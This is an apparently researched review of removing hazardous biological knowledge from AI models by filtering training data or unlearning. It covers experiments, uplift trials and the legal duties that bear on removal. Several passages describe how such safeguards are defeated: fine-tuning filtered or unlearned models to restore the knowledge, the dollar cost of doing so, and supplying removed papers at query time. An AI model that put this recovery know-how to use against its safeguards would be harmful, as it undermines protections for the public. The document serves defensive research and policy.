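*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering works by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some trained on about 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and others on the same amount of filtered text. The filtering targeted the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover.

The filter had two stages. The first searched for terms that another model had extracted from the 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP forget set. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier predicted whether each remaining document contained the unwanted knowledge or only shared some vocabulary with it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

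The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter discarded every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. The weak filter added the classifier in the final part and discarded only 5.0% of documents there. The classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the keywords alone would have removed.

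Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, much as RMU does. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

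Filtering's advantage was clearest when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted relearning throughout. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

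This was a hard test in one way, because the attack used the same documents the researchers had built the filter from. But the models were weak by current standards, and a more capable model might learn more from the few documents the filter misses.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

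### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Models can learn from such fragments, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, which is like blacking out words in a book instead of withdrawing it.

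The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too small to have dangerous abilities. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a set of educational web pages, and the researchers then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on those pages. In the strictest version, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder. In a milder version, they left the marked tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them.

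Removing tokens from the training data reduced biology performance less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

The most striking result was a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", which compares two amounts of computing:

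Slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

If training the filtered model took 7,000 hours on a certain machine (an invented figure), an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well after one hour. Removing documents caused only about a 30-fold slowdown, so an unfiltered model would need about 233 hours to match a document-filtered model trained for 7,000 hours. The slowdown grew with model size because extra computing improved the unfiltered models' predictions of medical text much faster than the filtered models'.

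The exact figure may be unreliable because the researchers seem to have extrapolated it from a trend line. Their models' training compute varied by a factor of about 100, so an unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest amount would be smaller than any they trained.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard the knowledge is to recover, because an attacker starts with a finished model and adds the missing material. Rathi and Radford tested recovery separately by fine-tuning their models on medical papers. At the largest model size, full recovery took 13 times as much text after the strictest token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

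O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold over other safeguards. The two experiments covered different subjects, compared filtering with different unlearning methods and tested recovery differently, so either result could be unusual. The size of the advantage evidently depends heavily on how the experiment is set up.

A classifier will always make some mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything doubtful, but this discards more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

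Filtering can also lead a model to answer fluently but wrongly, as some filtered models did on health questions, which could mislead an honest user. A refusal would be better, but a model that has never encountered a subject might not recognise it well enough to refuse. Token-filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as unfiltered ones, without refusing many others, but document-filtered models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

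Filtering seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. They suggest that insulting someone takes no special knowledge, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents.

### Filtering viral proteins

Some biology models learn from molecules instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, trains on the amino acid sequences of proteins and learns to predict amino acids that researchers have hidden. Scientists can use it to estimate how a mutation would affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and their main safeguard has been filtering the training data.

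Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe two models trained on filtered data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, but they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had restored because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

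Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison by training filtered and unfiltered versions of ESM-2, an older family of protein models, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 in models trained on no viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both versions. Filtering therefore mattered more in larger models, as it had for medicine.

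The effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to predict hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse. The unfiltered models had been best at this family, so filtering could remove more ability there. A developer who looked only at the average could think that filtering had protected against many viruses when it had mainly affected one family.

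The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. This table shows how much computing these models needed to match unfiltered ones at predicting hidden amino acids. The paper gives the dollar cost for the largest model, and the other two costs use the same conversion rate.

| Number of weights | Cost of computing for recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million | About $1 |
| 650 million | About $14–15 |
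| 3 billion | $47–79 |

At every model size, recovery took less than half a percent as much data as the original training. The resources needed rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that they could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but the evidence comes from one training run per model version.

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less text to recover, as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more. One possible reason is that Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount at every size.

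### Relative and absolute recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues write that reversing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than reversing safeguards added after training. They also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Both can be true. If unlearning cost $1 to reverse and filtering cost $80, filtering would be 80 times more resistant but still very cheap to undo. The ratio helps a developer choose between methods, but to decide whether a model is safe to release, the developer has to compare the actual cost with what an attacker could afford.

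The cost estimate for *Deep Ignorance* is rough. It assumes that four fine-tuning runs took 17 hours in total on two processors, which puts one run at about $50. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost about $170, which is still trivial. A more important problem is that the estimate assumes 10,000 steps are enough to reverse the filtering, whereas *Deep Ignorance* presents that as the length of attack its models resisted. Full recovery might therefore cost more, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

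Computing is only one part of the total:

Recovery cost = computing + data + skill

Unlike an unlearned model, a filtered model has never learned the hazardous material, so an attacker needs that material to train the model on it. The figures in this table are invented, though $80 is close to the highest cost for the protein models.

| Model | Computing | Data | Skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
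| Unlearned | $1 | $100 | $2,000 | $2,101 |
| Filtered, missing data in a public database | $80 | $100 | $2,000 | $2,180 |
| Filtered, missing data hard to collect | $80 | $30,000 | $2,000 | $32,080 |

When the filtered data is available in a public database, filtering raises the total cost of recovering the removed knowledge by less than 4%, even though computing costs 80 times as much. When the data is hard to collect, filtering makes recovery about 15 times as expensive.

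The protein models resemble the case with a public database, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Written knowledge about weapons may be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and suggest that a good set of training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This estimate is plausible but uncertain, because the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions, nobody has established how good the data must be, and capable AI models could make sorting through published papers much cheaper.

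Filtering creates a risk because the removed documents form a ready-made collection of the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs. Other developers should be equally careful, since gathering this material is the most demanding part of restoring the knowledge to a model, and a leak could make that step unnecessary.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

Someone who has the papers that were filtered out may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but very easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Filtering had removed particular facts, but the models could still read and still knew the ordinary science needed to understand the text.

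A model that can search the web may therefore find the pages its developer removed from the training data. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when they had the abstract. But every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract.

A company that hosts a model can control what the model reads, for example by blocking hazardous pages from its search results. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest keeping sensitive material in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. These controls wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because users can connect it to any search tool or document.

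O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can find a page by searching probably adds little, because the person using it could find the same page. That may be true of a single fact, but a model could also find the page faster, explain it, combine it with other sources and help when something goes wrong. Measuring how much this helps takes experiments with people.

### What a model adds to web search

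Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than with other available tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large comparison. In it, 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group could use only web search, another used an advanced model before its public release, and a third wrote a plan with web search and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

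The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological plans that people wrote with its help.

This is less reassuring than it may seem. Each group in the biology part had only 45 to 49 people, and the standard was strict, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. Most of the researchers worked on the study while at Amazon, which develops AI models.

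Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web plus leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

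The models may still have helped a little. People who used them got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anywhere from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling.

Models helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 working alone had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities by early 2025.

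The gap may be partly due to the manual skill that laboratory work requires, which a chatbot can't supply, but the models' bad advice was also a problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a new analysis of the conversations and notebooks from the 2025 trial. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 of the 77 people with access to models had chosen suitable materials. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, so a new trial might find more uplift.

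The studies don't provide a single measure of uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing written plans, computer tasks and laboratory work. It also argues that the benefit depends on the user. A person working alone mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but still has to do the practical work. An organised group can make better use of the same information by pooling its skills and equipment.

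Filtering can remove only the help that a model adds to other sources, so removing a fact that people can already find through web search changes little. Filtering could matter more if the model explains difficult papers or diagnoses problems that no web page describes. None of these trials compared people using a filtered model with people using an unfiltered one when both groups also had web search. That comparison would show much more directly whether filtering makes anyone safer.

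### What developers do now

Most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a developer used a careful filter or a short list of banned words.

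Beam, a recent open-weight model, has about 501 billion weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out duplicates, explicit material and personal data, but leaves filters for particular harms to future work. Reflection AI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and in its tests Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of them. The company thus relied on suppression for hazardous knowledge, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to undo that suppression by fine-tuning.

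The Amazon researchers also reported using suppression. After finding uplift in the radiological plans, the developers trained the model on examples of the concerning requests and updated its content moderation system. The model then stayed below the study's thresholds in a follow-up test. Suppression is a more reasonable choice for a hosted model than for one with open weights.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering as promising but safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall. It notes that developers cannot easily be sure they have found all the harmful material in large training datasets. Filtering can also conflict with what customers want. Programming skill helps with both legitimate work and cyberattacks, so removing everything useful to an attacker would ruin a model that many people buy for writing software.

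Rathi and Radford suggest reducing this conflict by reserving a fully capable version for approved users, as Li and colleagues did for unlearning. In the medical experiments, filtering had most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later instead of training a second model from scratch. The developer would then have to secure the fully capable version's weights, because anyone who stole them would not need to reverse the filtering.

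## Legal duties to remove knowledge from models

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to filter hazardous material out of training data or unlearn it later. When the law restricts what a model contains, it usually does so to protect personal data or copyright. Regulators have made companies delete whole models, and a German court has ordered one company to stop storing six songs in a model's weights. None of the laws in this table requires developers to remove a class of hazardous knowledge.

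| Law | What it can require | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Erasing personal data, and possibly a whole model | In force, but its reach into weights is disputed |
| US consumer protection | Deleting models built on unlawfully obtained data | Applied to one company at a time |
| Copyright | In Germany, no longer storing memorised works in weights | German rulings not final, English court disagreed |
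| EU AI Act | Reducing serious risks by a method the developer chooses | Applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Screening training data and correcting models that produce banned content | Applied since August 2023 |

### Erasing personal data

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data. The *Google Spain* ruling had created this right against search engines only, and the GDPR extended it in 2018 to every organisation that controls personal data. A request must meet one of six grounds, such as that the organisation obtained the data unlawfully. Five exemptions protect free expression, public health and research, among other things.

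The right to be forgotten is hard to apply even without AI. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that regulators found 205 violations in the right's first five years, 41% of them by organisations that misjudged whether a request was valid. Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition system on billions of photographs from the internet, had trouble with erasure in its dataset, before anyone had to consider the model's weights. It could not find all the pictures of a person who asked for erasure, because it had never labelled them by person. Several regulators fined the company in 2022.

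Whether Article 17 also covers trained models is still in dispute, as Bogen and colleagues point out, although machine-learning researchers often assume that it does. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection regulator took the view that large language models hold no personal data, which would mean there is nothing in them to erase.

The EU's privacy regulators jointly took a more cautious view that December. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Someone who holds the weights can try more methods than a chatbot's user, so a model might pass this test on its developer's servers and fail it after an open release.

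If a company broke the law when it trained a model, a regulator can order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. Where that is impossible, the order can cover the whole dataset or the model itself. The regulator must consider whether the order is proportionate, including what it would cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. But if the company can show that the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A company that can prove it has removed the personal data may therefore keep its model, which gives it a strong reason to look for removal methods that work.

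The EDPB mentions unlearning only as an optional safeguard that could help a company justify using personal data. People could report that a model had repeated their data, and the company could reproduce the problem and try to make the model unlearn the data. A company could also wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while removal is still easy.

As Bogen and colleagues argue, it would be extreme to read Article 17 as requiring a developer to delete an entire model because one person asked. A developer could group requests and retrain once per group, but it might still have to retrain the same model many times.

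### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used consumer-protection and children's privacy law to make companies delete models, a remedy often called algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept photographs from deactivated accounts. It had to delete those photographs and any facial recognition models it developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

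Deleting a model removes everything it has learned, including what is useful. That loss was tolerable for specialised systems like these, but it would be very large for a general language model. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose matching the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning for lesser violations up to deletion for the worst. They also warn that a company might offer an incomplete technical fix to escape a more serious penalty.

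These orders punish companies for how they obtained their data, so they would be hard to use against a model that had learned dangerous biology from lawfully obtained papers.

### Memorised songs and articles

Copyright owners have recently had some success arguing that a model's weights contain copies of their work. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that memorised lyrics are reproductions both in the model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). EU law lets companies copy works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, but the court ruled that this exception did not cover the training itself. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that a simple request for a song's chorus was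 enough to convince the court that the model had memorised it. The case is now before a higher court in Munich (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*).

The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns, but short prompts had produced close copies of songs such as "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) notes that the ruling is not final and covers training in the United States as well as use in Germany. The court ordered Suno to stop storing six works "as parameters or other data structures" in its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* (2026).

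The Suno order separately bans storing the works and producing infringing versions of them. An output filter might satisfy the ban on production but not the ban on storage. However, the court found the stored copies by prompting the model, so a filter that blocked every such prompt would hide the evidence that the songs were in the weights without removing them.

Courts elsewhere have taken different approaches. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English High Court judge held in November 2025 that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy", the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Getty was due to challenge the decision in the Court of Appeal a year later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court did not consider whether weights are copies.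 It treated memorisation only as a risk that a model's outputs would harm the market for the books, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The evidence was also weaker than in Munich, since an expert could not get any of the models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books.

An EU-wide answer may take some time. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, has sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice about both the chatbot's training and its responses. On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to treat the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. The Court does not have to follow his advice.

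Szpunar also concluded that a chatbot can in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves articles from the web to answer a question (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Removing an article from the model's weights would not prevent this kind of infringement.

None of these rulings would help much in removing hazardous knowledge, because copyright protects how a fact is expressed, not the fact itself. A model that explains a dangerous method in new wording does not infringe copyright.

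### Rules that come closer to hazardous knowledge

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale threats, such as those to public health and security. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) notes that the first draft of the Act's code of practice listed cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among these.

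The final code, from July 2025, kept both. It gives filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, alongside output filters and training a model to refuse. Whatever measures a company chooses must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

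The Act might therefore require removal indirectly. Output filters offer little protection once weights are public, so removing dangerous biological knowledge could be the only adequate measure other than withholding the weights. A developer that kept the same model on its own servers might comply by suppressing dangerous answers.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, similarly leaves the method to developers. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help from a model with biological weapons.

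China regulates training data more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use data from lawful sources. If a service offered to the public produces illegal content, its provider must stop the output and correct the model, for example by further training. Under a technical document from February 2024, developers are to sample each data source and reject it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They must also filter the data they keep. The banned content ranges from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

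A percentage limit works for websites full of banned content but not for hazardous knowledge. A scientific journal with one dangerous paper in every thousand would fall far below a 5% limit, even though that paper might be the only one that mattered.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, says developers should not train models on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. This recommendation is very close to a removal duty, but the framework is not legally binding and does not define which data is sensitive.

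### Partial and full compliance

Marino and colleagues think unlearning could help companies comply with the AI Act if researchers and lawmakers close several gaps. They identify six possible uses, including correcting inaccurate models and reducing dangerous outputs. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance with the law, but accept that it may have limited benefits.

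The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Marino and colleagues deliberately leave the GDPR aside and the AI Act often requires less than complete erasure. A high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, so unlearning some of the mislabelled training examples might be enough. By contrast, a person with a valid claim under Article 17 of the GDPR can demand the erasure of all their data, so a method that removes only most of it falls short.

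Marino and colleagues also concede that unlearning cannot repair every violation. They assume that if a company trains a model on a work whose copyright owner had opted out of text and data mining, the violation happens during training. Unlearning could then only prevent further violations in the model's answers.

Marino and colleagues' list of unsolved problems on weapons closely matches the objections from Bogen and colleagues. They see these as research problems that deserve more effort, while Bogen and colleagues regard part of the mismatch as fundamental because models generalise. The second view seems more convincing as a warning against promising complete removal. But a law on hazardous knowledge could be useful if it required only that getting help become measurably harder.

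Marino and colleagues want lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply. That could encourage research, but it would be premature for open-weight models, since a little retraining reverses most current methods. A law that required a result rather than a specific method would leave room for filtering and better techniques.

### A hypothetical duty

If a legislature required developers to remove from their models any knowledge that would substantially help someone make certain pathogens more dangerous, developers could not comply until the law settled several questions that data-protection and copyright law answer easily or can ignore.

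Under copyright law, the owner of a work can complain, and under the GDPR, the person the data is about can, but hazardous knowledge has no owner to make a complaint. If anyone could send a binding notice, developers would probably receive many mistaken ones, as search engines have with copyright. Marino and colleagues also warn of malicious requests, which could damage a model or waste its developer's computing resources. A single public authority should therefore issue the notices, though researchers and members of the public could send it evidence. The authority would have to show that a particular model gives substantial help beyond what people can get from a web search.

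The notice must also describe its target without becoming a guide. The authority could publish a broad category and keep the detailed list of papers and test questions confidential. But developers would need some of that detail to build their filters, and every company that held the list could leak it. Suppose 20 companies each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of each other (these figures are invented). The chance of at least one leak in five years would be:

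1 − 0.98^(20 × 5) ≈ 87%

If only the authority held the list, with the same 2% annual chance, the figure would be about 10%. It would be safer for developers to build filters from the public category and for the authority to run the secret tests itself. Developers would then learn their scores but not the questions, so a developer whose model failed might not know what to fix.

A developer can also accidentally reveal what it was told to remove. Hutson and colleagues cite research in which differences between a model's versions before and after unlearning leaked information about the deleted data. If the original is already public, releasing a cleaned version might point people to the knowledge the authority considers most dangerous.

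Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, 2025) distinguish between a system that never learned something or has forgotten it exactly, one that has forgotten it imperfectly, and one that knows it but does not act on it. They argue that people with different complaints may need different kinds of forgetting. For hazardous knowledge, the law could accept the third kind, suppression, in a hosted model if the company monitors attempts to get past it and protects the weights from theft, but it should require removal from open weights.

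This distinction would make the duty much heavier for open-weight developers than for companies that host their models. Open-weight developers would probably object that it favours large companies. The difference is still justified where it follows from what users can do with the weights, but the authority should set the same limit on how much help each kind of model ultimately provides.

### Setting a test and a recovery cost

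One possible legal test is how closely the altered model matches one retrained without the forget set. In the version that Marino and colleagues give, P and Q are the probabilities of some outcome *B* for the altered and retrained models, and every possible outcome must satisfy:

P(B) ≤ e^ε · Q(B) + δ and Q(B) ≤ e^ε · P(B) + δ

The numbers ε and δ limit how far the altered model may differ from the retrained one. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, an outcome that has a 10% chance with the retrained model must have a chance between about 9% and 11% with the altered model.

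Requiring the two distributions to match would be a poor legal test for hazardous knowledge. Marino and colleagues note that measuring them directly is not feasible for large models. Even a perfect match would not show that the model cannot work out the dangerous answer.

It would be better to test how much it costs to get the help back. Let *R* be the recovery cost of a model and *A* the cost of getting equally good help from the cheapest other source. A determined person will pay the smaller of the two:

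Cost to the user = min(R, A)

These figures are invented:

| Situation | Recovery cost, *R* | Cheapest other source, *A* | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | $50 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Stronger removal | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Very strong removal | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Very strong removal, after a rival releases an unfiltered model | $100,000 | $200 | $200 |

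The law should therefore require that recovering removed knowledge from a model be at least nearly as hard as getting it through the easiest alternative. A stricter requirement would gain nothing until that alternative became harder. The authority would have to review the required difficulty often, because one new model could make the requirement nearly worthless.

No tester can prove that recovering removed knowledge takes a lot of effort. Testers can only estimate the effort from the easiest method they have found, and someone may find an easier one later. Aslam and colleagues point out that tests for unlearning usually cover known weaknesses and offer little assurance against new methods of extraction. An approval should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year for a hosted model. For open weights, the authority would need a larger margin of safety, because nobody can withdraw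 them if the estimate is wrong.

Independent testers should choose their own fine-tuning settings, since the results depend heavily on them. They should test the model with and without relevant papers supplied. They should also test nearby subjects such as ordinary virology, with a limit on how much performance the model may lose there, because otherwise a developer could pass by making its model bad at biology.

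### Appeals and copies already released

When a host takes down a video by mistake, it can put the same file back. Restoring knowledge that a developer has removed from a model is slower, because the developer must either retrain the model or return to an earlier version. The law could require developers to store the original weights securely while an appeal is open. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but someone might steal the dangerous model.

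Developers could appeal against a notice that was too broad, but the notice would also affect people who use the model. A vaccine researcher who gets poor answers needs a way to find out whether the model is restricted in that area and to ask for access. Publishing the broad category of restricted knowledge would help researchers identify a restriction. A panel of scientists with access to the confidential list could decide requests for access within a fixed period, such as 30 days. The GDPR's record suggests that the panel's members would often disagree about borderline cases. Their published decisions should at least give the number of appeals and how many succeeded.

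The duty would be easiest to enforce against a hosted model, which a company can replace for all its users. Under Article 17, an organisation that must erase personal data it has made public also has to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data. A similar rule for open weights could require the developer to notify the companies that host or use its model and send them a cleaned version. The authority could order large hosting sites to delete the old version.

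Private copies would remain. The Take It Down Act's rule on known identical copies would also be little help in finding public ones, because even slight fine-tuning changes the weights and produces a different file. Hosts would have to test what a suspicious model can do. For old models, the law could realistically demand notification and removal from major sites, but not complete recall.

### Arguments over a mandate

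The main argument for a mandate is that developers have too little incentive to remove dangerous knowledge voluntarily. A company that filters out dangerous biology pays for the work and may end up with a less useful model, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A competitor that skips the filtering saves money and undermines the careful company's effort, since people can use the unfiltered model instead. If all developers of leading models had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers to the others by complying.

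A mandate would also bring outside scrutiny. Developers have published very little about what they filter and how well the filtering works. Even if the law only required developers to submit models for testing, and not to remove knowledge, regulators would learn how serious the problem is.

These arguments assume that the law covers enough of the market. The Suno ruling shows that a court may try to regulate training in another country, but an order is of little use if the developer has no staff, customers or assets within the court's reach. If good unrestricted models remain available abroad, the mandate would burden compliant developers and do little to stop a determined person.

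The most serious harm would probably be to defensive research, since vaccine developers and security staff need some of the same knowledge as attackers. Giving approved researchers an unrestricted model would reduce this harm, but students, small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries may struggle to get approval. A regulator has to weigh the benefit of a mandate against the discoveries these people would miss, and could easily give those discoveries too little weight because they are hard to count.

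Secrecy creates a different danger, because the public cannot check a confidential list and an authority could gradually add material that is embarrassing or politically unwelcome rather than dangerous. China's training-data rules already provide for screening out political content, using the same keyword lists and classifiers that a developer would use for weapons information. Publishing the whole list would prevent this abuse but defeat the purpose of the duty.

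A statute could limit the risk by defining a few narrow categories that only the legislature can extend. Independent scientists and judges could inspect the full list, and each entry could expire unless the authority showed again that the knowledge was dangerous. These safeguards would not satisfy people who object to any secret restriction on knowledge. They also depend on inspectors who are willing to overrule the authority, which is hard to guarantee when officials say lives are at stake.

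Another objection is that unlearning methods are not ready. A law that required unlearning today might lead companies to meet a weak benchmark and then claim that their models were safe. Hutson and colleagues criticise a similar tendency in privacy law, where companies treat protection as a technical step to complete in advance instead of a continuing obligation. The objection is a good reason not to prescribe a method, but a weaker reason to do nothing about open releases, because later methods would not help with weights that people had already downloaded. A legislature could begin by requiring testing before the release of the most capable open-weight models, and require removal only where testers found that a model gave substantial help that people could not easily get elsewhere.
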